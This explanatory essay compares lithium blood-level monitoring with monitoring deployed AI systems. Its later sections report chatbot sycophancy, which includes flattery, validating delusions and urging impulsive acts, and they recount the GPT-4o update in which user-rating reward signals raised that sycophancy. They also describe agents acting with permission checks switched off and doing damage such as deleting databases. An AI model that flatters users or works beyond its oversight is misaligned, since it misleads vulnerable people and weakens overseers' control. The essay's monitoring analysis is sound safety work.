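# Therapeutic drug monitoring as a model for monitoring deployed AI systems

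## How lithium is dosed by its level in the blood

Therapeutic drug monitoring means measuring the amount of a drug in a patient's blood and adjusting the dose to keep that amount within a target range. A standard example is lithium, a simple salt that psychiatrists prescribe for bipolar disorder, in which periods of mania (abnormally raised mood and energy) alternate with periods of depression. The same dose of lithium produces different blood levels in different people, and the toxic level is only slightly above the effective one. Doctors therefore need to know more than how many tablets a patient takes.

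Deployed AI systems may present a similar difficulty. A provider can count a user's messages or minutes, but the same product may affect two users very differently. A counterpart to the blood test might help, but that depends first on what makes the test worth doing in medicine.

Most drugs can be dosed without measuring their level in the blood. *Therapeutic Drug Monitoring of Antimicrobial Drugs in Neonates* (Touw and van den Anker, 2021) gives the example of high blood pressure. The doctor starts a fixed dose of a diuretic (a drug that makes the kidneys pass more water), checks the patient's blood pressure after a few weeks, and adjusts the dose accordingly. Doctors have no similar way to check the effect of long-term lithium treatment, because its purpose is to prevent episodes of illness that may be months away. In a 1967 study described in *The Rise of a Legend* (Fountoulakis, 2025),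 patients had relapsed about every eight months on average before they started lithium. Waiting for a relapse to show that the dose was too low could therefore take most of a year, and would put the patient through another episode.

### From dose to level

The nominal dose is the amount on the prescription. The blood level is the concentration of the drug in the fluid part of the blood, which laboratories call plasma or serum depending on how they prepare the sample. Lithium levels are usually given in millimoles per litre (mmol/L). The level a given dose produces depends on clearance, the volume of plasma freed of the drug per unit of time. If a patient's clearance is 25 millilitres a minute, the kidneys remove as much lithium each minute as 25 millilitres of plasma contain.

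The higher the level, the more lithium those 25 millilitres hold, and the more leaves the body each minute. When a patient starts a regular dose, the level climbs until the amount leaving each day equals the amount coming in. This balance is the steady state, and a short formula describes it:

average level = absorbed dose per day ÷ clearance

A daily dose of 900 mg of lithium carbonate supplies about 24.4 mmol of lithium, because each millimole of the compound weighs 73.89 mg and contains two millimoles of lithium. If a patient absorbs the whole dose and clears lithium at 25 mL/min, or 36 litres a day, the average level is 24.4 ÷ 36, or about 0.68 mmol/L, which is within the usual target for long-term treatment. On the same dose, a patient with a clearance of 40 mL/min averages about 0.42 mmol/L, which is probably too low, and one with a clearance of 12.5 mL/min averages about 1.35 mmol/L,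 which is near the toxic range.

Clearance also sets how quickly the level settles. A drug's half-life, the time the body takes to halve the level once dosing stops, equals 0.693 times the volume through which the drug spreads, divided by the clearance. *Lithium Augmentation in Treatment‐Resistant Depression* (Acero‐González, Guzman and colleagues, 2025) gives that volume as 0.5 to 0.9 litres per kilogram of body weight. The table below is for a 70 kg person with a volume of 0.7 litres per kilogram. Its times to steady state are four half-lives, the rule that Touw and van den Anker use. By then the level has moved about 94 per cent of the way to its steady value.

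| Clearance (mL/min) | Litres cleared per day | Average level on 900 mg a day (mmol/L) | Half-life (hours) | Time to steady state (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 57.6 | 0.42 | 14 | 2.4 |
| 25 | 36 | 0.68 | 23 | 3.8 |
| 12.5 | 18 | 1.35 | 45 | 7.5 |

The patient in most danger also takes the longest to show a high blood level. On the third day of treatment, the patient in the bottom row would average only about 0.9 mmol/L, and the level would still rise by another half.

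The top row of the table is an extreme case, and the bottom row is closer to typical than it looks. Grandjean and Aubry (2009), in *Lithium*, give a total clearance of 10 to 40 mL/min and a half-life of 18 to 36 hours, with 80 to 100 per cent of the dose reaching the blood. At 80 per cent absorption, every level in the table would be a fifth lower. Acero‐González and colleagues give a typical clearance of 15 to 30 mL/min for adults with normal kidneys, and a half-life of 40 to 50 hours for people with poor kidney function. *Population Pharmacokinetics and Dosing Regimen of Lithium in Chinese Patients* puts clearance at 0.909 litres an hour, or about 15 mL/min, for a typical 62 kg patient on 600 mg a day. The formula gives this patient an average level of 0.74 mmol/L, on two-thirds of the dose in the example.

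Within the usual range, the blood level rises nearly in proportion to the dose, so a doctor can easily use a measured level to adjust the dose. To average 0.70 mmol/L, the patient who clears lithium quickly would need about 1,490 mg a day, and the patient who clears it slowly would need about 465 mg.

Calculating a lithium dose from the patient's weight, age and kidney function cannot yet replace the blood test. In *External Evaluation of Population Pharmacokinetics Models of Lithium in the Bipolar Population*, Lereclus, Boniffay and colleagues (2023) compared the predictions of ten published models with measured levels in 46 patients from a clinic in Marseille and 89 people from earlier studies. To pass, a model had to keep its median error in either direction within 30 per cent and its overall bias within 20 per cent. Only one model passed on both sets of patients. On the clinic's patients,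 the median error ranged from about 25 per cent for the best model to 138 per cent for the worst. Seven of the ten tended to predict levels lower than the true ones, which is dangerous because a doctor relying on them could prescribe too much. Even the 30 per cent limit is loose for lithium, since an error of that size around 0.70 mmol/L spans 0.49 to 0.91. Only two of the models took account of kidney function, so better ones may come.

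### The target range and the toxic range

The therapeutic range is the band of blood levels in which a drug usually works without serious toxicity. *What is the optimal serum level for lithium in the maintenance treatment* (Nolen, Licht and colleagues, 2019) reports the recommendations of an international task force of specialists. For adults in long-term treatment, the task force recommends 0.60 to 0.80 mmol/L. A doctor can lower the level to 0.40 to 0.60 if the patient responds well but tolerates the drug poorly, or raise it to 0.80 to 1.00 if the response is insufficient and the patient tolerates the drug well. For people over 65, a majority of the task force favoured starting at 0.40 to 0.60, but it reached no consensus.

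The evidence for these numbers is weaker than their two decimal places suggest. Nolen and colleagues looked for trials that had randomly assigned patients in remission to different, pre-set lithium levels, and found none that met all six of their criteria. After they loosened the criteria, seven trials qualified. Four found fewer relapses at higher levels and three found no significant difference. The recommendation is based on a survey of the 50-member task force. Of the 33 members who completed it, 94 per cent endorsed the adult range.

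Ordinary patient records cannot settle this question because doctors raise the dose in patients who are doing badly. High levels are then associated with poor outcomes even if the drug works. The same problem arises wherever somebody adjusts a dose by watching its results.

An accident in a trial comparing lithium with the drug quetiapine and with placebo got around part of this problem. An automatic system was supposed to alert doctors to adjust the dose whenever a patient's lithium fell outside 0.60 to 1.20 mmol/L. It seems to have failed, and 137 patients stayed below 0.60 for reasons that probably had little to do with how they were doing. Patients between 0.60 and 0.80 relapsed at about a third of the rate of those on placebo, while patients between 0.40 and 0.60 relapsed at the same rate as those on placebo. That would make 0.60 a sharp threshold for benefit. An older follow-up, however,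 put the threshold nearer 0.40. Relapses in one year were about equally rare at 0.40 to 0.59 and at 0.60 to 1.00 (15 and 18 per cent), but jumped to 62 per cent below 0.40. That follow-up was small and mixed bipolar patients with others who had only depression. Nolen and colleagues conclude that some patients do well between 0.40 and 0.60 and that there is no rationale for prescribing below 0.40.

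At the other end, Suwansaksri, Preechasuk and Kunavisarut (2018), in *Nonthionamide Drugs for the Treatment of Hyperthyroidism*, list the signs of long-term overexposure by level:

- from 1.5 to 2 mmol/L, nausea, vomiting, diarrhoea, trembling hands and drowsiness;
- from 2 to 2.5 mmol/L, muscle twitches, jerking eye movements, slurred speech, unsteadiness and confusion;
- above 2.5 mmol/L, kidney impairment, reduced consciousness, seizures, coma and death.

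These bands are approximate. Suwansaksri and colleagues add that toxic symptoms may appear even within the therapeutic range, and Rijavec and Večerić-Haler (2026), in *Lithium in Bipolar Disorder*, say the same of long-term users, so a reading of 0.8 does not rule out poisoning in a patient who is trembling and confused.

The therapeutic index is the toxic dose or level of a drug divided by the effective one. Nolen and colleagues put it at about 2 for lithium. This roughly matches the blood levels, since dividing the toxic level of 1.5 by an effective level of 0.80 gives 1.9, and dividing it by 0.60 gives 2.5. *Narrow Therapeutic Index Drugs* cites a US regulation that counts a drug's therapeutic ratio as narrow if the lowest toxic concentration is less than twice the lowest effective one, so lithium is close to the cutoff. If a correctly dosed patient's clearance halves, the patient will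 be in or near the toxic range on the same dose.

### When to take the sample

A lithium level is hard to interpret without knowing the time of the last dose. Lithium in the blood peaks one to two hours after a patient swallows a standard tablet (four to five for slow-release tablets), then falls, first as the drug spreads into the tissues and then as the kidneys remove it. A sample drawn while the drug is still spreading would mostly reflect how recently the patient took a tablet. Acero‐González and colleagues say the spreading is generally complete after eight to ten hours.

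Clinicians usually take the blood sample 12 hours after the dose, give or take an hour. For a patient who takes lithium in the evening, or morning and evening, this means a morning blood test before the next tablet. The fixed hour makes results comparable between patients and with the target range, which refers to 12-hour samples. Some of the older trials were lax about timing. One drew blood anywhere between 12 and 16 hours after the dose, and another did not report the time.

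The 12-hour level differs from the average level that the formula gives. With two doses a day, a sample taken just before the morning dose is below the average because the level is then near its lowest. A doctor can use the formula to estimate the average level a dose will produce, and the sample to see where the patient is on the scale that the task force used. The doctor also has to wait for steady state before taking the sample, about four to seven days after the patient starts the drug or changes the dose, because an earlier sample will understate the level the patient will reach.

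The UK's schedule follows from these facts. As Heald, Holland and colleagues (2021), in *Can we check serum lithium levels less often without compromising patient safety?*, summarise it, the national guideline body NICE recommends a test every week until the level is stable, then every three months for the first year. After that the interval is six months for people under 65 and three months for everyone older. A change of dose, a new medicine or another illness calls for extra tests. (Practice often departs from the schedule.)

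Heald and colleagues also examined how stable lithium levels are, using 46,555 test requests for 3,371 people at three UK centres between 2012 and 2018. About 74 per cent of results were between 0.40 and 0.99 mmol/L, 20 per cent were lower and 6 per cent were higher. When a result was in that range, the next one was too in 84.5 per cent of cases. Patients at 0.80 to 0.99 had a one in ten chance of reaching 1.0 or more at the next test, compared with one in fifty for those at 0.40 to 0.79. Stability varied little with age, which the guideline uses to set the testing interval, but varied considerably with the patient's results over the previous year. When all of those earlier results were in range, 89 per cent of later ones were too, compared with fewer than 75 per cent for patients who had been out of range more than half the time. Heald and colleagues therefore propose six-monthly tests for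 anyone with a year of results between 0.40 and 0.79, whatever their age.

### Why the level moves when the dose does not

The kidneys handle lithium much as they handle sodium. They filter both out of the blood and then return most of each. About 60 to 80 per cent of the filtered lithium goes back in the first stretch of the tubules. Anything that makes the body retain sodium makes it retain lithium too. Rijavec and Večerić-Haler describe the main causes.

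Dehydration is among the most common causes of a rise in lithium level. Vomiting, diarrhoea, fever, hot weather or drinking too little can reduce the body's fluid volume. The kidneys respond by retaining sodium, and lithium accumulates. A low-salt diet has the same effect. Declining kidney function lowers lithium clearance directly, and since kidney function falls with age, a dose that suited a patient at 50 may be too high at 70.

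Other medicines also raise the lithium level. Thiazide diuretics, a common treatment for high blood pressure, raise it by 30 to 50 per cent, which would take the middle patient in the table from 0.68 to between 0.88 and 1.02 mmol/L. Anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen reduce blood flow through the kidney's filters, and even a short course for a fever or back pain carries some risk. ACE inhibitors and angiotensin receptor blockers, which also treat high blood pressure, raise the level too. Pregnancy lowers it. Acero‐González and colleagues report that clearance can rise by as much as 63 per cent in the last three months, which would take the same patient down to about 0.42 mmol/L on an unchanged dose.

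The kidneys remove lithium, which over years also weakens their ability to concentrate urine. Roughly 40 per cent of long-term users pass more than three litres a day and have to drink enough to replace it. If an illness stops them drinking, they dehydrate quickly, and their lithium level rises when they are least able to notice. Rijavec and Večerić-Haler write that most lithium poisonings result from treatment and are preventable, because somebody added a medicine or raised the dose and did not recheck the level in time.

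### Where the practice came from

Drug-level testing grew out of Second World War malaria research on quinacrine, a drug sold as Atabrine that doctors had used since 1931. Taggart, Earle and colleagues (1948), in *Studies on the Chemotherapy of the Human Malarias. V*, write that its dosing was largely empirical until 1942, when chemists developed simple and reliable ways of measuring it in the body. Many clinicians thought quinacrine ended an attack more slowly than the older drug quinine. The measurements explained why, showing that the tissues absorbed so much quinacrine in the first days that little remained in the blood. The remedy was a larger dose at the start, and the Army's recommended regimen changed in 1943.

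That year the US Army followed the Atabrine levels of 250 men at Fort Knox, under the general supervision of the physiologist James Shannon. According to the Armored Medical Research Laboratory's *Investigation of the Effects of Activity and Environment on Atabrine Therapy* (1943), the average level in a group was predictable. It was proportional to the weekly dose and moved half the remaining distance to its final value each week. Doubling the first week's dose brought it to that value by the end of the week. But individual levels varied widely, from 5 to 85 micrograms per litre among men on identical doses in a group that averaged 12.

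Taggart and colleagues then compared plasma levels with treatment outcomes in 32 cases of malaria that they had induced by inoculation. Among the 29 cases that responded, a plasma level of about 25 micrograms per litre separated lasting cures from temporary relief, with only two exceptions. The doses for the two outcomes overlapped far more. A total of 0.51 grams cured one patient, while 0.59 grams gave another only temporary relief. They called the plasma level "a more reliable datum than the oral dosage".

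The Army used the measurements from a few hundred men to choose one better regimen for all soldiers instead of testing each soldier's blood. The new regimen was 0.1 grams twice daily for a week, then 0.1 grams a day. This was defensible for quinacrine because none of the 250 men had shown a clear toxic reaction, so the Army could set the common dose on the high side. Taggart and colleagues accepted that the occasional man with an unusually low level would get too little protection.

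Lithium has a narrow margin between an effective dose and a toxic one. In 1949 the Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported striking improvement in ten patients with mania. He could not measure their blood levels and took his doses from nineteenth-century practice. His first patient, known as WB, recovered, relapsed after he stopped taking the drug, and resumed it. WB died in May 1950. Cade recorded the cause as lithium poisoning and gave up the treatment.

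In Melbourne, Charles Noack and Edward Trautner kept using the same doses but added a blood test. Their colleague Victor Wynn had raised the money for a flame photometer, an instrument that identifies and measures metals by the light they give off in a flame. It was there to measure sodium and potassium, but it could also measure lithium. Noack and Trautner treated about a hundred patients, reduced or stopped the drug when signs of poisoning appeared, and published in 1951. No patient died or was seriously poisoned, but without a comparison group it is unclear how much of that was due to the blood test and how much to close observation. The average lithium level was about 1.0 mmol/L, and the highest, 2.1, was in a patient with no signs of poisoning.

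The Danish physician Mogens Schou measured lithium levels in his controlled trial of 1954 and, Fountoulakis notes, likewise found no strong link between levels and signs of toxicity. A more precise photometer became available in 1958. Buclin, Thoma and colleagues (2020) write in *The Steps to Therapeutic Drug Monitoring* that monitoring became widely available during the 1960s for lithium and a handful of other drugs, including the heart drug digoxin and the epilepsy drug phenytoin. It spread largely by trial and error, with few randomised trials to show that it improved results.

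### When measuring a level is worthwhile

Clinical pharmacologists have written several checklists for deciding which drugs to monitor. Buclin and colleagues list six criteria, Touw and van den Anker list eight, and *Revolutionizing Therapeutic Drug Monitoring with the Use of Interstitial Fluid and Microneedles* gives four traditional questions. These checklists overlap heavily and can be reduced to five conditions.

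1. The safe range is narrow. If toxic levels lay far above effective ones, doctors could give everybody a generous dose and be done, much as the Army did with quinacrine. A drug for which this is impossible is a narrow-window drug.

2. Equal doses give unequal levels. What counts is the size of the differences relative to the safe range. *On the Slow Diffusion of Point-of-Care Systems in Therapeutic Drug Monitoring* calls monitoring crucial when the variation in a population is larger than the therapeutic range. Lithium clearance varies up to fourfold between people, while the top of the standard target is only a third above the bottom. Buclin and colleagues add that the differences must be hard to predict from what the doctor already knows about the patient, since otherwise a calculation would do.

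3. The level predicts the effect better than the dose does. Without this a blood test only adds a number. The prediction need not be perfect, and for lithium it plainly is not, given the patient who was well at 2.1 and those who show poisoning within the normal range. It has to be good enough to mark out a band in which most patients do better than they would outside it.

4. The effect cannot be observed directly and in time. Where it can, doctors should watch the effect. Warfarin, which prevents blood clots, is a dangerous drug with large differences between patients, yet doctors adjust it by how long the blood takes to clot and do not measure warfarin itself. Buclin and colleagues regard such a marker as preferable to a drug level whenever it is easy to assess and responds quickly to a change of dose.

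5. A reliable test exists, and its result can change the dose in time. Touw and van den Anker rule out monitoring where no laboratory method is available or where the dose cannot easily be adjusted. Reliability covers the patient as well as the laboratory: a single reading has to represent the person's usual level, and so the level must not swing widely from one week to the next under the same dose. The harm must also be reversible once the level comes down, and the treatment must last long enough for a correction to matter. People take lithium for years, and its level settles within about a week of a change in dose.

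## What could stand for dose, level and effect in a deployed AI system

Before testing an AI system against the five conditions for drug monitoring, someone has to decide what counts as its dose, level and effect. AI companies already measure a good deal about their products in use, but they have not agreed on what to measure or what a normal reading would be.

### What monitoring after deployment means

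In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a survey of the field, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). It defines monitoring as any type of measurement of an AI system once it is in at least partial working use. This covers the system and whatever interacts with it directly, but not broader matters such as economic trends. The definition includes only measurement, whereas drug monitoring also includes adjusting the dose.

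Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025, with 33 specialists from federal agencies, 26 outside experts and 157 participants in a larger meeting of NIST's AI Consortium. They sorted the participants' remarks and excerpts from the papers into themes. This gives a record of what practitioners find difficult, but not a test of whether any method works. They divide monitoring into six categories:

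- functionality, or whether the system continues to work as intended;
- operations, or whether its infrastructure provides a consistent service;
- human factors, or how people and the system interact;
- security, or where the system is open to attack and misuse;
- compliance with laws, standards and guidelines;
- large-scale impacts, or whether the system promotes "human flourishing".

A counterpart to the blood test would belong mostly under human factors. Rao and colleagues found a wider range of problems in this category than in the others, and suggest that researchers may have neglected it. One of these problems is that providers often know little about who is using a system, although one workshop participant pointed out that the stakes change if the users are children or doctors.

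Rao and colleagues conclude that best practices, validated methods and even a common vocabulary are at an early stage. Workshop participants asked how to establish a baseline (the reading to expect when nothing is wrong) and how far a reading should depart from it before somebody acts. A provider that scored a chatbot's flattery at 6 out of 10 would have no equivalent of the recommended range that a doctor uses to interpret a lithium result.

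### The counterparts

The table below matches four elements of lithium treatment with two uses of AI: a chatbot that people turn to for emotional support, and an agent, which is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code. This definition of an agent comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models. The match between the columns is an inference, since the studies of these systems did not propose lithium monitoring as a model.

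| Lithium treatment | Chatbot for emotional support | Agent acting with permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal dose | Minutes and messages | Permissions granted |
| Blood level | Strength of a trait such as flattery or relationship-seeking | Autonomy actually exercised |
| Patient differences | The user's vulnerability and memory settings | The user's supervision and the agent's environment |
| Clinical effect | Dependence or delusion | Damage done |

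The top row lists forms of nominal use, which a provider can count without inspecting any content. Harm depends more on effective exposure, meaning how strongly the system's behaviour acts on a particular user, given its content, its duration and the user's susceptibility. Nobody can observe effective exposure directly, so a provider would need a measured signal, a quantity it can read from the model or its conversations and use as a doctor uses a drug's blood level.

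The gap between nominal use and what actually happens is easiest to see with agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask for approval before each action by default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 per cent of these requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off. Two people with the same permission setting could therefore supervise the agent very differently, if one read every command and the other clicked through. (In August 2026 Anthropic made an automated check of each action the default on several plans.)

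Anthropic estimates Claude Code's autonomy partly by how long it works before it stops. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, nearly twice as long as three months earlier. This is a rough measure, because a faster model finishes the same work sooner without being less autonomous.

Permissions alone are a poor guide too. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic concludes that autonomy depends on the user and the design of the product as well as on the model. Similarly, the level of a drug in the blood depends on both the dose and how well the patient's kidneys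 clear it.

Anthropic has rated damage on a scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file, which the user can reverse, scores 0. Deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. The last row of the table lists only harms, but too little lithium also leaves a patient unprotected. Whether an AI system can be too weak in the same sense depends on what the user needs from it.

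### Differences that a level would catch, and those it would miss

A blood test detects a high lithium level caused by poor kidney function, but not poisoning at an ordinary level. The third row of the table includes both kinds of difference. Supervision resembles kidney function because it changes how much autonomy a given set of permissions produces. The environment resembles a patient's sensitivity because the same command might delete a scratch file on one computer and customer records on another.

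A chatbot's memory settings probably act like a patient's kidney function. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used two weeks of conversations from 38 people to study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. Models were generally more likely to agree too readily when they had these conversations as context. User memory profiles produced the largest increases, such as 45 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compares three memory systems across five models and reports more sycophancy with these systems than when a model receives the earlier chats directly. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts what to remember.

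In a large experiment with people, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) gave some participants a chatbot that remembered their earlier conversations and others one that didn't (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). Participants clearly noticed the memory, but it had little effect on most outcomes. This points the other way from the two studies of sycophancy but is compatible with them, because they measured what models wrote and Kirk and colleagues measured how people responded. Kirk and colleagues also controlled how strongly their chatbot sought a relationship, which may have limited how much memory could change it.

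Vulnerability is closer to sensitivity, because the same flattering reply may do more harm to a person in crisis. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300. Vulnerability may also change the level, since *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations with emotionally vulnerable users often move a model away from its usual character. A provider that measured only the chatbot would detect that change, but not the user's greater susceptibility.

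### Three meanings of "level"

"Level" could mean the model's internal state, the content of its replies, or the exposure a user has accumulated.

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them through a series of layers to produce the next word. Researchers call the intermediate numbers activations. A trait often corresponds to a direction, a particular pattern across these numbers. To find one, researchers can average the activations recorded while the model displays the trait, then subtract the average recorded while it does not. They can later measure the strength of the trait by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the pattern and adding up the results.

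Suppose a model had only two activations, 3 and 1, and its direction for flattery were (0.6, 0.8). The reading would be 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. Real models have thousands of activations in each layer, but the arithmetic is the same. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a provider might look for those as well as flattery.

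Researchers can also strengthen or weaken a trait in the model's behaviour by adding a direction to the activations or subtracting it from them. A direction used this way is called a steering vector. In the example, adding half of the flattery direction changes the activations to 3.3 and 1.4 and raises the reading to 3.1.

Kirk and colleagues trained their steering vector on about 15,900 pairs of replies, with one reply in each pair seeking a relationship with the user and the other avoiding one. An algorithm adjusted the vector until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and the others less likely, while subtracting it did the reverse. A multiplier set the strength, from −1 (most distant) through 0 (no change) to +1 (most relationship-seeking). Each unit raised the model's score for relationship-seeking by 2.39 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.78 and 1.83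 for two other models given written instructions. Steering was also hard to override. When simulated users asked for a different manner mid-conversation, the score of a strongly steered model moved by less than 0.25 points, while the scores of models given written instructions moved by about 4.

Kirk and colleagues compare their multiplier to the dose of a drug, since they chose it for each participant. The table above puts the strength of a trait in the row for blood level instead, because nobody prescribes the strength that users of an ordinary chatbot receive. The median model released in 2025 behaved roughly like theirs at a multiplier of 0.28. An internal reading also falls short as a blood test because only someone with access to the model's inner workings can take it, and because it describes the model rather than the user, which makes it more like testing the tablet.

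The content of the replies is easier to examine. Automated classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories, can do this, and they are now often language models given a written question about the text. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used 25 of them. One checks whether the chatbot has used a pet name such as "honey", and answers yes, no or unsure. Five broad classifiers first look for themes such as loneliness or dependence, and the twenty narrower ones run only if a relevant theme is found. A conversation is flagged if any one message tests positive, so long conversations are more likely to be flagged by mistake.

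Sharma and colleagues used a four-step scale from none to severe. For distorted beliefs, failing to correct a minor error counts as mild, validating a questionable belief as moderate, and confirming a delusion as severe. The classifier's rating was within one step of the human rating over 95 per cent of the time. This is a loose standard, since random guesses would meet it 50 to 75 per cent of the time.

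The content of a model's replies can change even when a user's habits stay the same. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance. A user who sent the same messages after the update would probably have received less flattery.

Accumulated exposure is the closest of the three to a blood level, which reflects several days of doses minus what the kidneys have removed. To calculate it, a provider would have to link a user's conversations over time and decide how quickly the effect of old ones fades. For lithium, the half-life gives that rate, but no half-life has been established for flattery. Phang and colleagues did part of this by calculating the share of each user's conversations that a classifier flagged. But a share can understate heavy exposure, since 60 flagged conversations out of 300 make only 20 per cent, while 2 out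 of 4 make 50. Sharma and colleagues argue that repeated instances compound, but for privacy reasons they could analyse only single conversations.

Dose, level and effect may not match, as an invented case shows. Dana has talked to a chatbot every evening since her divorce three months ago. In 40 of those conversations, the chatbot agreed too readily with her suspicions about her sister.

| Evening | Dana's request | Internal reading for flattery | Undue agreement in the reply | Flagged conversations so far |
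|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | A scene in which a courtier flatters a king | High | None | 40 |
| Tuesday | Advice about her sister, whom the chatbot's memory describes as a liar | Usual | Strong | 41 |
| Wednesday | A recipe for soup | Usual | None | 41 |

A provider that relied on the internal reading would step in on Monday, when the chatbot had flattered only a fictional king. One that relied on the replies would step in on Tuesday. One that relied on the running total would have a reason to step in on all three evenings, including the one when Dana only wanted soup. Forty-one conversations may do Dana little harm if she has a friend who regularly tells her that the chatbot is wrong, but someone with nobody else to talk to might be in trouble after ten.

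### Where the comparison does not apply

Many uses of AI have a wide safe range. Sharma and colleagues found a moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, values or actions in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 per cent of those about software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use. These rates partly reflect differences in who asks about each topic, but they suggest that a provider could monitor conversations like Dana's and leave much of a chatbot's traffic unmeasured. Users can also undo much of what agents do. Anthropic judged only 0.8 per cent of nearly a million sampled actions by agents built on Claude to be irreversible.

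Other systems affect everyone in much the same way. If a navigation service directs all drivers to a closed bridge, its provider should correct the map, just as a manufacturer should recall a contaminated batch of tablets without waiting for blood tests. Much of what Rao and colleagues call operational monitoring concerns such faults, including outages that affect every user.

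## The case for measuring each user's exposure

In 1968 and 1969, phenytoin poisoning broke out among people with epilepsy in Australia. *Outbreak of anticonvulsant intoxication in an Australian city* (Tyrer, Eadie and colleagues, 1970) reported that every affected patient in Brisbane was taking the same brand. The dose on the label had not changed, but several months earlier the manufacturer had changed the excipient, the inactive powder that fills out the capsule. In 87 per cent of the patients the phenytoin level was above the therapeutic range, and a lower dose relieved the poisoning in all of them.

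The old filler was calcium sulphate and the new one was lactose. In *Are Excipients Inert?*, Silva, Davies and Löbenberg (2018) explain that calcium sulphate had reduced the amount of phenytoin patients absorbed, and that they absorbed much more with lactose. Doctors had unknowingly set the old doses for a capsule that delivered less than its label stated. The chemistry is still uncertain. Researchers in the 1970s thought the drug and the filler reacted inside the capsule before patients swallowed it. Silva and colleagues found no reaction between the dry powders but found one when they added water, so moisture from the air may have played a part.

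Phenytoin is especially sensitive to such a change because the liver's enzymes can remove only so much of it in a day. At steady state:

average level = K × amount absorbed per day ÷ (M − amount absorbed per day)

M is the most drug that the enzymes can remove in a day, and K is the level at which they work at half that rate. Suppose a patient has an M of 500 mg and a K of 5 micrograms per millilitre. Absorbing 350 mg a day gives a level of 5 × 350 ÷ 150, or about 12, near the bottom of the therapeutic range of 10 to 20. If a new capsule raises the absorbed amount by a fifth, to 420 mg, the level rises to 5 × 420 ÷ 80, or about 26. The same increase in absorption would raise a lithium level by only a fifth.

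The Brisbane outbreak illustrates the premise of individual monitoring, that what reaches the user can change even when the provider's setting stays the same. It also shows an advantage of measurement over prediction. A doctor who found a high blood level in a patient with signs of poisoning had reason enough to cut the dose, without knowing about the filler. Blood tests did not identify every case, since about one in eight affected patients had a level that was not above the range. Because the fault lay in one brand, testing a sample of its users would probably have revealed it, so individual readings were most useful for deciding how far to reduce each person's dose.

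*An outbreak of digoxin intoxication* (1977) reports a similar episode with the heart drug digoxin, which followed an unannounced change by the manufacturer. Announcing a change and testing it first may not be enough to prevent harm. In July 2018 Pfizer announced minor changes to its phenytoin capsules. The new capsules had passed a bioequivalence test, which showed that people absorbed the old and new versions to a similar extent on average. Medsafe (2019), New Zealand's medicines regulator, still noted three reports of seizures associated with the change and advised against switching brands. Three reports are weak evidence, because people with epilepsy may have seizures on any capsule. But some patients may absorb the new version differently even when the averages are similar.

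### An update that users did not choose

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. It did not announce the update because it expected the change to be subtle. Users who had changed no settings now had a noticeably more sycophantic chatbot. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

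OpenAI trains its models partly by rating their replies on several measures, called reward signals, and making highly rated replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy much as calcium sulphate had limited the absorption of phenytoin in Brisbane.

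Before the release, the updated model did well on fixed sets of test questions, and most signs from a trial with a small number of users were that they liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the company's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

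The trial with users measured whether they liked the new model, which was the wrong thing to measure because people often enjoy flattery. It was a little like asking patients whether they liked the new capsule. A laboratory that measures phenytoin will detect an excess whatever caused it, but it has to know to look for phenytoin. Anyone who wants to copy the blood test for AI systems similarly has to know which behaviour to measure. OpenAI could have caught the change with a score for sycophancy, and it has since added such tests, but they might miss the next problem if it isn't sycophancy.

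OpenAI watched early use for two days and concluded by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The company found and corrected the fault without measuring any user's exposure. This is evidence that individual readings are unnecessary when a change is large and sudden and affects everyone.

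Smaller or more uneven changes are harder to find that way. OpenAI reported that memory had worsened the effects of sycophancy in some cases, although it had no evidence that memory broadly increases sycophancy. Suppose all users start with the same rate of undue agreement, and an update doubles it only for the 2 per cent with the longest memory profiles. The average would rise by only 2 per cent, which a provider would probably miss. A provider that measured each user, or at least compared groups of users, could find the people affected.

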